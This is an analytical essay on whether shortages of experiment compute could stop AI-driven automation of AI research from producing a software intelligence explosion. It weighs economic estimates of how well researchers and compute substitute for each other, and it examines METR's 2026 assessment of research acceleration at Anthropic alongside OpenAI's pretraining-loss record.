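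Another argument that more thinking can make up for fewer experiments is that AI can improve by several routes, such as better software around a model or methods that work in small trials. Only one of them has to avoid being limited by the shortage of chips, since researchers would move to whichever route made the best use of abundant labour. To reject this argument, a sceptic has to hold that every route either runs short of experiments or soon stops yielding gains.

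Davidson estimates that $\rho$ lies between $-0.2$ and 0, and that a software intelligence explosion has a 10–40% chance of happening despite compute bottlenecks. According to the note, values in that range make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that the difference appears sooner, since $\rho = 0$ already gives three times the speed of $\rho = -0.2$ when labour has grown a thousandfold.

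### What companies bought when chips got cheaper

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the borrowed number with a measured one. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can't replace researchers with chips will go on buying the two in roughly the same proportion, just as an airline with enough planes for its pilots won't buy more because planes are on sale. A company that can replace one with the other will shift towards chips. If companies minimise their costs, the formula for $F$ leads to

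$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

where $w$ is pay and $r$ is the price of a unit of computing. So $\sigma$ is the slope of a line through the data: the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing.

With $E$ measured as raw compute, the slope was 2.58, which means a tenfold fall in the relative price of computing goes with a 380-fold rise in compute per researcher. Labour and chips would then be such good substitutes that a fixed stock of chips would not cap progress.

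But some methods show their value only in large runs, so Whitfill and Wu also tried counting frontier-scale experiments, dividing each company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models. With this measure, they estimated $\sigma$ at $-0.10$, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative $\sigma$, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of large experiments rises too.

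The same purchases can suggest that researchers and compute are substitutes or that they are complements, depending on how compute is measured. Suppose that computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold, and a company responds by giving each researcher a thousand times as much compute. Measured in raw compute, the company has bought far more of the input that got cheaper, as it would if the two were substitutes. Measured in frontier-scale experiments, it has bought exactly as many per researcher as before, even though each now costs a hundred times as much relative to pay, which suggests that the two are complements.

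The data behind the frontier-scale estimate have a serious weakness. Companies don't publish their research compute year by year, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a report by The Information that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio was different but steady, the estimate isn't affected. But a fixed ratio means, as they acknowledge, that the number of frontier-scale experiments is constant by assumption. The regression also controls for training compute, and its measure of research compute is training compute divided by three. The two therefore cancel, leaving only the relation between prices and the number of employees. The result would have been the same whatever the companies had really spent on experiments.

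The raw-compute estimate is also uncertain. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way, the estimate fell to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but 0.89 implies complements, whereas values above 1 imply substitutes. The cap implied by 0.89 is still high, about 300 times today's pace at $\alpha = 0.5$. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair. But the estimates do show that the answer depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to those models.

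### A hundred-million-fold increase in compute

The history of the field is a cruder test, but it covers much larger changes in the inputs. Since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the deep learning boom, the compute available for AI experiments has grown roughly 100-million-fold, and the number of people working at the frontier has grown perhaps a thousandfold. Compute per researcher has therefore risen about 100,000-fold, and neither compute nor the number of researchers has become a hard limit.

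This is hard to reconcile with a low $\rho$. If researchers and compute had mattered equally in 2012 and $\rho$ had been $-0.4$, the field would now have far too few researchers for its chips. Ten per cent more compute would speed up research by about 0.1%, and sensible companies would spend around 1% of their research budgets on computing. At $\rho = -0.2$ they would spend 9%, but companies actually spend more than half.

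It is difficult to defend $\rho = -0.4$ by arguing that compute was the scarce input in 2012 and has only now caught up. Compute's share of the budget would have had to start at 99.7% to end at three quarters. Doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would then have achieved almost nothing, which is hard to believe of a young field with so many ideas still to find.

Davidson accepted this argument against the version of the formula that uses raw compute, and took it as a further reason to put $\rho$ above $-0.2$. But the concession was partial, because the argument is much weaker if the scarce input is frontier-scale experiments. Training runs have grown so fast that a company can do no more of these experiments than it could ten years ago, and possibly fewer. Davidson guesses that research labour has grown about tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. If the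 inputs started out equal, a tenfold rise in labour at $\rho = -0.4$ would bring computing to 72% of the budget. That is close to the share the companies spend on it, although the equal starting point is arbitrary and the match may be a coincidence.

In the original note, Davidson argued that frontier-scale experiments can't be much of a bottleneck, because they have become rarer over ten years without algorithmic progress slowing down. They may have become rarer across the world, but it is less clear that they have within a single company. A company that used to spend $1 million on training a model and now spends $100 million can still run 500 trials at a thousandth of full size, provided it raises its budget for trials in the same proportion. On this account, progress kept up because spending did, and in a software explosion with a fixed stock of chips, the computing power for experiments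 could not keep growing in this way.

Another argument against the frontier-scale version is a thought experiment about a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, it would be odd for the gains from faster and better researchers to run out at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson considers this probably the strongest argument against a low $\rho$ for frontier-scale experiments. A sceptic can answer that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, while OpenAI clearly doesn't, since its researchers keep asking for more. The sceptic then has to accept that extra chips would be worth almost nothing to the slow company, even though it could use them for automated searches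 that need hardly any thought.

### Better algorithms with the same chips

The formula for $F$ describes research at one moment. It says how fast progress goes with given inputs, but an explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. For that, economists use a model of innovation developed by Charles Jones. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it improves:

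$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas. If $\phi$ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is constant. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. Whitfill and Wu work out when the growth rate of $A$ then keeps rising:

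| Elasticity of substitution | Research pace $F$ as $A$ grows | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ above 1 | grows in proportion to $A$ | $\phi + \lambda > 1$ |
| $\sigma = 1$ | grows in proportion to $A^{1-\alpha}$ | $\phi + (1-\alpha)\lambda > 1$ |
| $\sigma$ below 1 | approaches its cap | $\phi > 1$ |

The condition in the bottom row is very hard to meet. If $\phi$ were above 1, a fixed team of human researchers would make ever faster progress with no help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So if the inputs are complements, an explosion reaches a top speed and then slows as ideas get harder to find.

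But this table assumes that the compute needed for each experiment never falls, which is doubtful. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability also halves the compute needed to test ideas on such models. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs double, so $F$ doubles whatever the value of $\sigma$, the condition in the top row applies to every case, and the cap disappears. This is Davidson's strongest reply to Epoch, because it removes the premise that one input stays fixed.

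More thinking can make up for fewer experiments only if the cost of experiments falls about as fast as the cost of running AI researchers. Most experiments are training runs, while a working AI researcher is a trained model producing text, so a technique that speeds up one may not speed up the other. Whichever improves more slowly would then limit progress. The outcome also depends on how an AI company uses its efficiency gains. If it uses each gain to train a more capable model on the same chips, a frontier-scale experiment still takes as many chips as before, and the company can't run any more of them. It could instead hold its models' ability fixed for a while, keep making them cheaper to run, and use the resulting enormous workforce to develop the next big model. But the ideas that workforce found through small tests might not hold up in the big model.

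Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of that problem, in which capability is $C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$, where $T$ is training compute and $A$ is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$, so with a fixed stock of chips capability cannot exceed $T^2$, however good the research is. They also suggest that the limit might be less strict in practice. Perhaps the field has found methods that favour large training runs because companies kept building larger ones, and so had good reason to look for such methods. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do.

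### When progress would feed on itself

All the conditions in the table can be restated with one number, the *return to research effort*, $r = \lambda/(1-\phi)$, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and AI labour is all that research needs, and fades if $r$ is below 1. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. With returns that high and no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

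Those estimates measure research effort by the number of published papers and leave out compute. Ho and Whitfill added compute, assuming $\sigma = 1$ (the Cobb-Douglas case) and that computing makes up about two thirds of research spending. Under these assumptions, the middle row of the table requires $r/3$ to be above 1, which reduces the estimated returns to between 0.4 and 0.6. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's growth is similar. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in language models roughly tripled each year. These figures put $r$ just under 1 before the correction for compute and at about 0.3 after it.

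So even without a hard cap, a shortage of experiments could stop the acceleration. But Davidson, who also assumed $\sigma = 1$, wrote that returns to AI software research are "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. Setting $\alpha$ at one half instead of two thirds explains only part of the disagreement, because all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would still be below 1. The threefold correction is too large if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. The underlying data are also poor. Paper counts in language research miss ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which came from computer vision, and figures for OpenAI miss what it learned from universities. Academic research probably grew more slowly than the companies did, so including it would raise $r$.

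*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a newer calibration, divides the feedback into the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per chip. It shows that an explosion requires returns above 1 on both. It estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for research per chip, and 49% of its simulations produce an explosion. The model leaves out experiment compute. A correction of only a tenth for this would bring the 1.07 below 1, and Ho and Whitfill's correction is two thirds.

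Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach that avoids having to know $\sigma$. They follow an improvement once around the loop, from better algorithms to a more capable model, from there to more productive research, and back to better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The ratio $g_A/g_R$ is the return to research, or the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, which here includes staff and compute. The next term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much research effort rises when models get more capable. The last, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. The three are multiplied together, so a low value for any of them weakens the whole loop. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower $\varepsilon_{R,C}$.

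To fill in the numbers, they assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year, which makes the return to research 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. Across past models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold. They assumed that better algorithms help as much as extra compute, so raising the index by one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. With a return to research of 1, the loop keeps going only if that one-point rise makes research 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

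The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, another recent model, Anthropic's staff estimated their *uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies their output, at about four. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded.

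The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to people's work, which is one input to research. If labour counts for a quarter of research effort and $\sigma$ is 1, four times the labour means only 1.4 times the effort, or about 2% a point. But an average over 16 points doesn't show recent changes, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the threshold.

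The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list widely different estimates of that rate. In the table, the rate varies and their other two numbers stay fixed.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, pretraining) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (frontier models, pretraining) | 0.83 | 18% |
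| 3 times (used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times (highest estimate, all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough, so the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on a figure that nobody outside the companies knows to within a factor of three. If the number of chips stopped growing, the rate for small models might be more relevant, and the threshold would then be far out of reach.

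Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay above it, because AI may speed up some parts of model training and not others. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. Total compute falls by just under half, and further work on that step saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Some steps also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

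METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has some direct evidence on how much extra AI labour helps. It asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, though this result comes from a single run. Experiments on NanoGPT are cheap, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to be what stopped the agents. They seem to have run out of good ideas, which is a limit on the quality of their thinking rather than the amount.

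### Experiments on experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of old data won't settle much, and that someone should run trials. A company could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. It could test systematically how often the methods that work best in small runs also work best in large ones, which would help show whether experiments must grow as frontier models do. It could also hold the training data constant to find out how much apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. But few organisations could run these tests at frontier scale, because that requires a frontier company's chips.

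Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both research labour and experiment compute between teams. Because that is expensive, they also suggest some cheaper versions. The cheapest is to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Such a survey could give a good, useful estimate of $\alpha$, but it could hardly determine $\sigma$. If labour doubles, the formula predicts a speed-up of 1.41 at $\rho = 0$ and 1.38 at $\rho = -0.4$, and managers can't judge progress precisely enough to tell these apart. If labour increases a hundredfold, the predictions are 10 and 3.9. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it can run a hundred times as many AI agents on a fixed allowance of chips for experiments. Another suggestion, using AI labour in place of human labour, could therefore test the formula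 at the large increases in labour that the dispute is about, as long as the agents are good enough at research for the result to be meaningful.

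## What measured rates of progress at AI companies show

Anthropic has unintentionally come close to running that kind of trial. AI now does much of its coding, while the computing power the company uses to train models has grown no faster than before. The extra labour should have sped up progress a lot if labour can easily replace experiments, but only barely if research depends tightly on them.

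The table gives rough predictions from the constant elasticity formula, assuming that labour and experiments are equally important at the start, that half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from larger training runs, and that training runs keep growing at their old rate. Each entry is the speed of overall progress, as a multiple of its speed before AI began to help.

| Elasticity of substitution | 4 times the research labour | 12 times | 100 times |
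|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.83 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold uplift in the spring of 2026. Their average guess for October was 12, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). At 12 times the labour, the predictions in the top three rows differ so little that telling them apart would require measuring progress to within about 10%. The bottom row is much easier to test, because any clear acceleration caused by AI labour would refute it. The predictions also depend on the weight given to experiments. If that weight is three quarters instead of a half, the 2.2 in the top row drops to 1.4.

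### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed records of training compute, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. They did not ask to try those models.

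METR measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic would make about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

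The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Such an index has to place easy and hard tasks on a single scale, and stretching the hard end makes recent gains look faster. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's scores may have understated its earlier models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

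Most of the team still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with a clear specification, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They based this on more than the index, but METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster.

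The redactions cover the evidence that would most help settle this dispute, including METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of particular bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Because the analysis is redacted, outsiders can't tell whether METR examined compute for experiments and found plenty, or simply found no sign of trouble yet.

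There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and it kept control of its own conclusions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague review that person's work. The result also surprised people who had studied the question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

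Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, it estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A separate METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

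### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was uncertain. It thought other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, though it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

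One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because testing an idea took a day or two of coding. AI now does much of that work, and they test many more ideas. So researchers' time limited these experiments, as it did the small runs that Forethought's interviewees described. The example doesn't show what happens to large runs, where chips cost far more than the setup work. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers had seen early signs of such contributions.

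Hiring is another possible cause of the speed-up, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commentator on LessWrong counted two mentions of hiring among the 11 researchers METR quoted, and guessed that the number of people working on capabilities was growing by 1.5 to 2 times a year. But staff growth explains an acceleration only if the company is hiring faster than it used to.

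Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, may also explain the acceleration, with almost no role for AI labour. They appeared in September 2024. Since then, Epoch AI finds, the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in response to METR's findings that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate in 2024, but its pace also roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was late to adopt the large-scale reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

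This fits the timing well and also explains why the industry as a whole has not doubled its pace twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much.

METR's data on unreleased models don't rule out this explanation. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. That is hard to believe given the unreleased models, which continue the faster trend. But nostalgebraist also expects a lasting change, because OpenAI's scores rose steadily at the new rate after 2024. On a graph, later scores should continue in a straight line if a new training method doubled the pace once, but rise more and more steeply if AI helps more with each generation.

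The data do not yet show which of these is happening. *dprkay's Shortform* redraws METR's graph under several assumptions. If the graph includes a jump at Mythos Preview, which belongs to a larger class of model than its predecessors, the pace afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to benefit from the model raises this to 1.69. The commentator's best guess was that the pace had been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had only recently reached double. We would expect AI assistance to steepen the line in this way, but the commentator warned that the error bars were large enough for the change to be noise.

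### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra worked out in three steps how much AI must have multiplied research labour if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. A model's capability depends on the product of the two, so their growth rates add up. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. Let $g_C$ be the growth rate of training compute, $g_A$ the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_A'$ its new growth rate. For overall progress to become $s$ times as fast,

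$$\frac{g_A'}{g_A} = s + (s-1)\frac{g_C}{g_A}.$$

When $s$ is 2, algorithmic progress has to become 3 times as fast if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms. Because METR's figures are uncertain, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.

The second step takes experiments into account. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, the pace of research rises only with the square root of labour. Doing research 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

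The third step adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Because Anthropic has been moving at that pace for months, Cotra raised the estimate to about tenfold, close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls, in which staff used emoji reactions to vote on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. METR treated this figure as very loose evidence. Cotra's result also depends heavily on the starting figure. The table shows the first two steps for the range of speed-ups that METR considered possible, assuming that training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally.

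| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labour needed, elasticity 1 | Labour needed, elasticity 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 2.9 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 3.9 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 22 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 1,700 times |

If AI had tripled the rate of progress, an elasticity of 0.71 would require an implausibly large amount of labour, and a low cap on research speed would be hard to defend. But if progress is 1.4 times as fast, the two elasticities require almost the same amount of labour, so the measurement can't distinguish between them.

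The third step may also matter more than Cotra allows. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and the return to research is 1, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. To keep algorithmic progress at twice its old speed for six months, a company would then need 12 times as much labour by the end. Keeping it at three times its old speed would require 81 times as much. Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold uplift, far less than 81. If their figure is about right, algorithmic progress has not run at three times its old speed for long, or returns to research are higher than 1, or something besides AI labour has helped.

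An earlier METR note by Thomas Kwa gives a much lower requirement. Kwa (2026) used a formula of Greenblatt's that gives labour slightly more weight:

$$\text{speed of research} = (\text{labour uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute})^{0.45}.$$

Kwa calculates that, with compute unchanged, research goes twice as fast when labour uplift reaches 3.5, while Cotra's figure is ten. Most of the difference arises because Kwa doubled the speed of research and development, whereas Cotra doubled the rate of capability growth, which partly comes from larger training runs that AI has not sped up. Kwa also did not account for new ideas getting harder to find.

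Kwa also tried to measure the uplift, using the amount of code merged instead of opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest formula gives an uplift of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8. That result barely changes however easily coding and other research work substitute for each other. If they are poor substitutes, coding must have become so fast that researchers have much more time for everything else, while if they are good substitutes, some of the extra code comes from researchers spending more time on it.

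A larger problem is that eight times as much code may not be worth eight times as much. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks, though with wide uncertainty. Correcting for these extra lines lowers the uplift to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate display of how a project's parts depend on each other. However, AI probably helps with more than coding. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5.

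By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 would make research about 1.7 times as fast. If half of progress comes from larger training runs, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast, which is the low end of what METR thought possible. Anthropic's models improved between June and October, so the uplift could have been 2.5 in the spring and higher in the autumn. But the estimates from counting code and from polling staff differ almost fivefold, and how strong the bottleneck appears depends on which is more accurate.

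### More chips for research

Both calculations assume that experiment compute stayed on its previous trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also give its researchers more chips for experiments.

Suppose research is three times as fast, and research compute is four times as large as the old trend would have made it. If labour and compute matter equally, the extra compute makes research twice as fast. Labour then only has to supply the remaining factor of 1.5, which takes an uplift of 2.25 instead of the 9 needed without the extra compute. Measured in doublings, AI labour would account for just over a third of the acceleration. If this had happened at Anthropic, the doubling would be evidence that experiments matter a lot, not that researchers can do without more of them.

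Even if research compute stayed on trend, as it may well have, AI's share of progress is smaller than its share of the acceleration, which is all that METR's 80% refers to. Kwa put the growth of compute at threefold a year, enough to multiply research effort by 1.6. If AI also multiplied researchers' output by 2.5 in the same year, labour would add about as much as compute. AI could then have caused all of the acceleration but no more than half of the growth in research effort, and less than half once new staff are counted.

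Running AI researchers is also getting more expensive. According to *dprkay's Shortform*, a graph from OpenAI shows that daily AI spending by the company's 90th-percentile researcher doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500. If that figure is based on customer prices, OpenAI's own cost may be a tenth of it, or $750. But at that rate of growth, even $750 a day would pass $20,000 within six months. The company would then have to find much cheaper ways to run its agents, or run them on chips taken from experiments.

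Anthropic and METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have given outsiders some idea of how Anthropic uses its chips, though it would not have measured how Anthropic divides compute between experiments and AI labour.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

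Pretraining loss is another measure of progress, and it doesn't depend on benchmarks that companies may train for. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. It had kept that text out of training, so the models could not have memorised it.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record with their colleague Tom Cunningham. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast, at about 0.156 a year. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall of 0.022 means that the model gives each correct next token about 2% more probability on average, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17% more.

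If compute grows at a steady rate, a scaling law predicts that loss will fall more and more slowly, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces it by less than the last. Loss fell faster instead, so either OpenAI's methods or the amount of computing it used must have changed. The size of the speedup is less certain. METR's researchers found that loss was falling between four and ten times as fast as before, depending on how they fitted the trend.

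An acceleration in early 2026 would fit with AI having begun to do much of the research, but *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, offers a more ordinary explanation. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before a model code-named Spud arrived around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers made the improvements gradually, but the improvements all showed up in the loss curve together when OpenAI solved its problems with large runs. The company could then train several larger models in quick succession because it had gathered far more chips than its earlier models used.

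The timing fits this explanation, since OpenAI's latest model came five or six months after Spud, and outsiders estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved the explanation but thinks any alternative has to do better.

If the improvements behind the 2026 models began in early 2024, the fall in loss should be spread over the whole period since then. As a rough estimate from METR's fitted lines, that gives about 0.06 a year instead of 0.156. This is still faster than 0.022, but 0.022 is an average that includes the two years when little progress reached OpenAI's base models. The rate before 2024 would be a better comparison, but the single line from 2022 to 2026 does not show it separately.

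If gw is right, the record supports the view that compute limits progress. The researchers had the ideas, but these did not produce better base models until OpenAI managed to train at a larger scale. More thinking could have helped only by solving the scaling problems sooner.

Anthropic's record gives this explanation some support. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, which would have left Anthropic with less to catch up on. However, the two companies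 measured loss on different text, so the sizes of the two falls are not directly comparable.

### When loss and benchmarks disagree

If OpenAI's base models began to improve several times faster in February 2026, one would expect its benchmark scores to start rising faster too. METR found no such change at that time in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own index.

In a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggested how benchmark scores could rise steadily while the loss curve bends. Models score higher if they predict text better or if they make better use of a long answer, for instance by trying several approaches to a problem and checking the results. OpenAI's earlier gains may have come mostly from better use of long answers, and its recent gains mostly from better base models. The researchers offered this as a hypothesis, and the note had less review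 than METR's usual reports.

Kaplan describes the opposite case, in which large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability, as measured by the Epoch index among other things, but hardly changed loss. This is because loss is measured on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. A company's finished models can therefore keep improving while its loss curve is flat, and a steep curve doesn't show that they are improving faster.

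Anthropic's acceleration appears in its benchmark scores from October 2025 and less clearly in its loss, while OpenAI's appears in its loss from February 2026 but not in its benchmark scores. This difference makes it hard to use one company's record to confirm the other's. If AI labour were speeding up every stage of model development at both companies, progress on both measures should eventually accelerate at both. This mixed pattern is easier to explain if each company made progress on a different stage at a different time, though AI may have helped with any of those stages.

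### Different bottlenecks, the same pace

Tom Davidson, who had earlier argued against a low cap on research speed, examined METR's result in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Davidson first wrote that a doubling of progress from more labour "rules out" the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold. Six days later, Davidson revised this to say that the doubling "counts against the most extreme bottleneck view", according to which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson also noted that the doubling doesn't test the more moderate view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

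The revised version is right. Suppose that AI has multiplied labour by 12 at one company and by only 3 at another. The first has an elasticity of 0.5, so its research can never go more than twice as fast, while the second has an elasticity of 1 and no cap. Under the assumptions used for the predictions above, overall progress at both companies would be 1.4 times as fast as before. If labour then rose to 100 times its original level at both, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast as before at the first company and 5.5 times as fast at the second.

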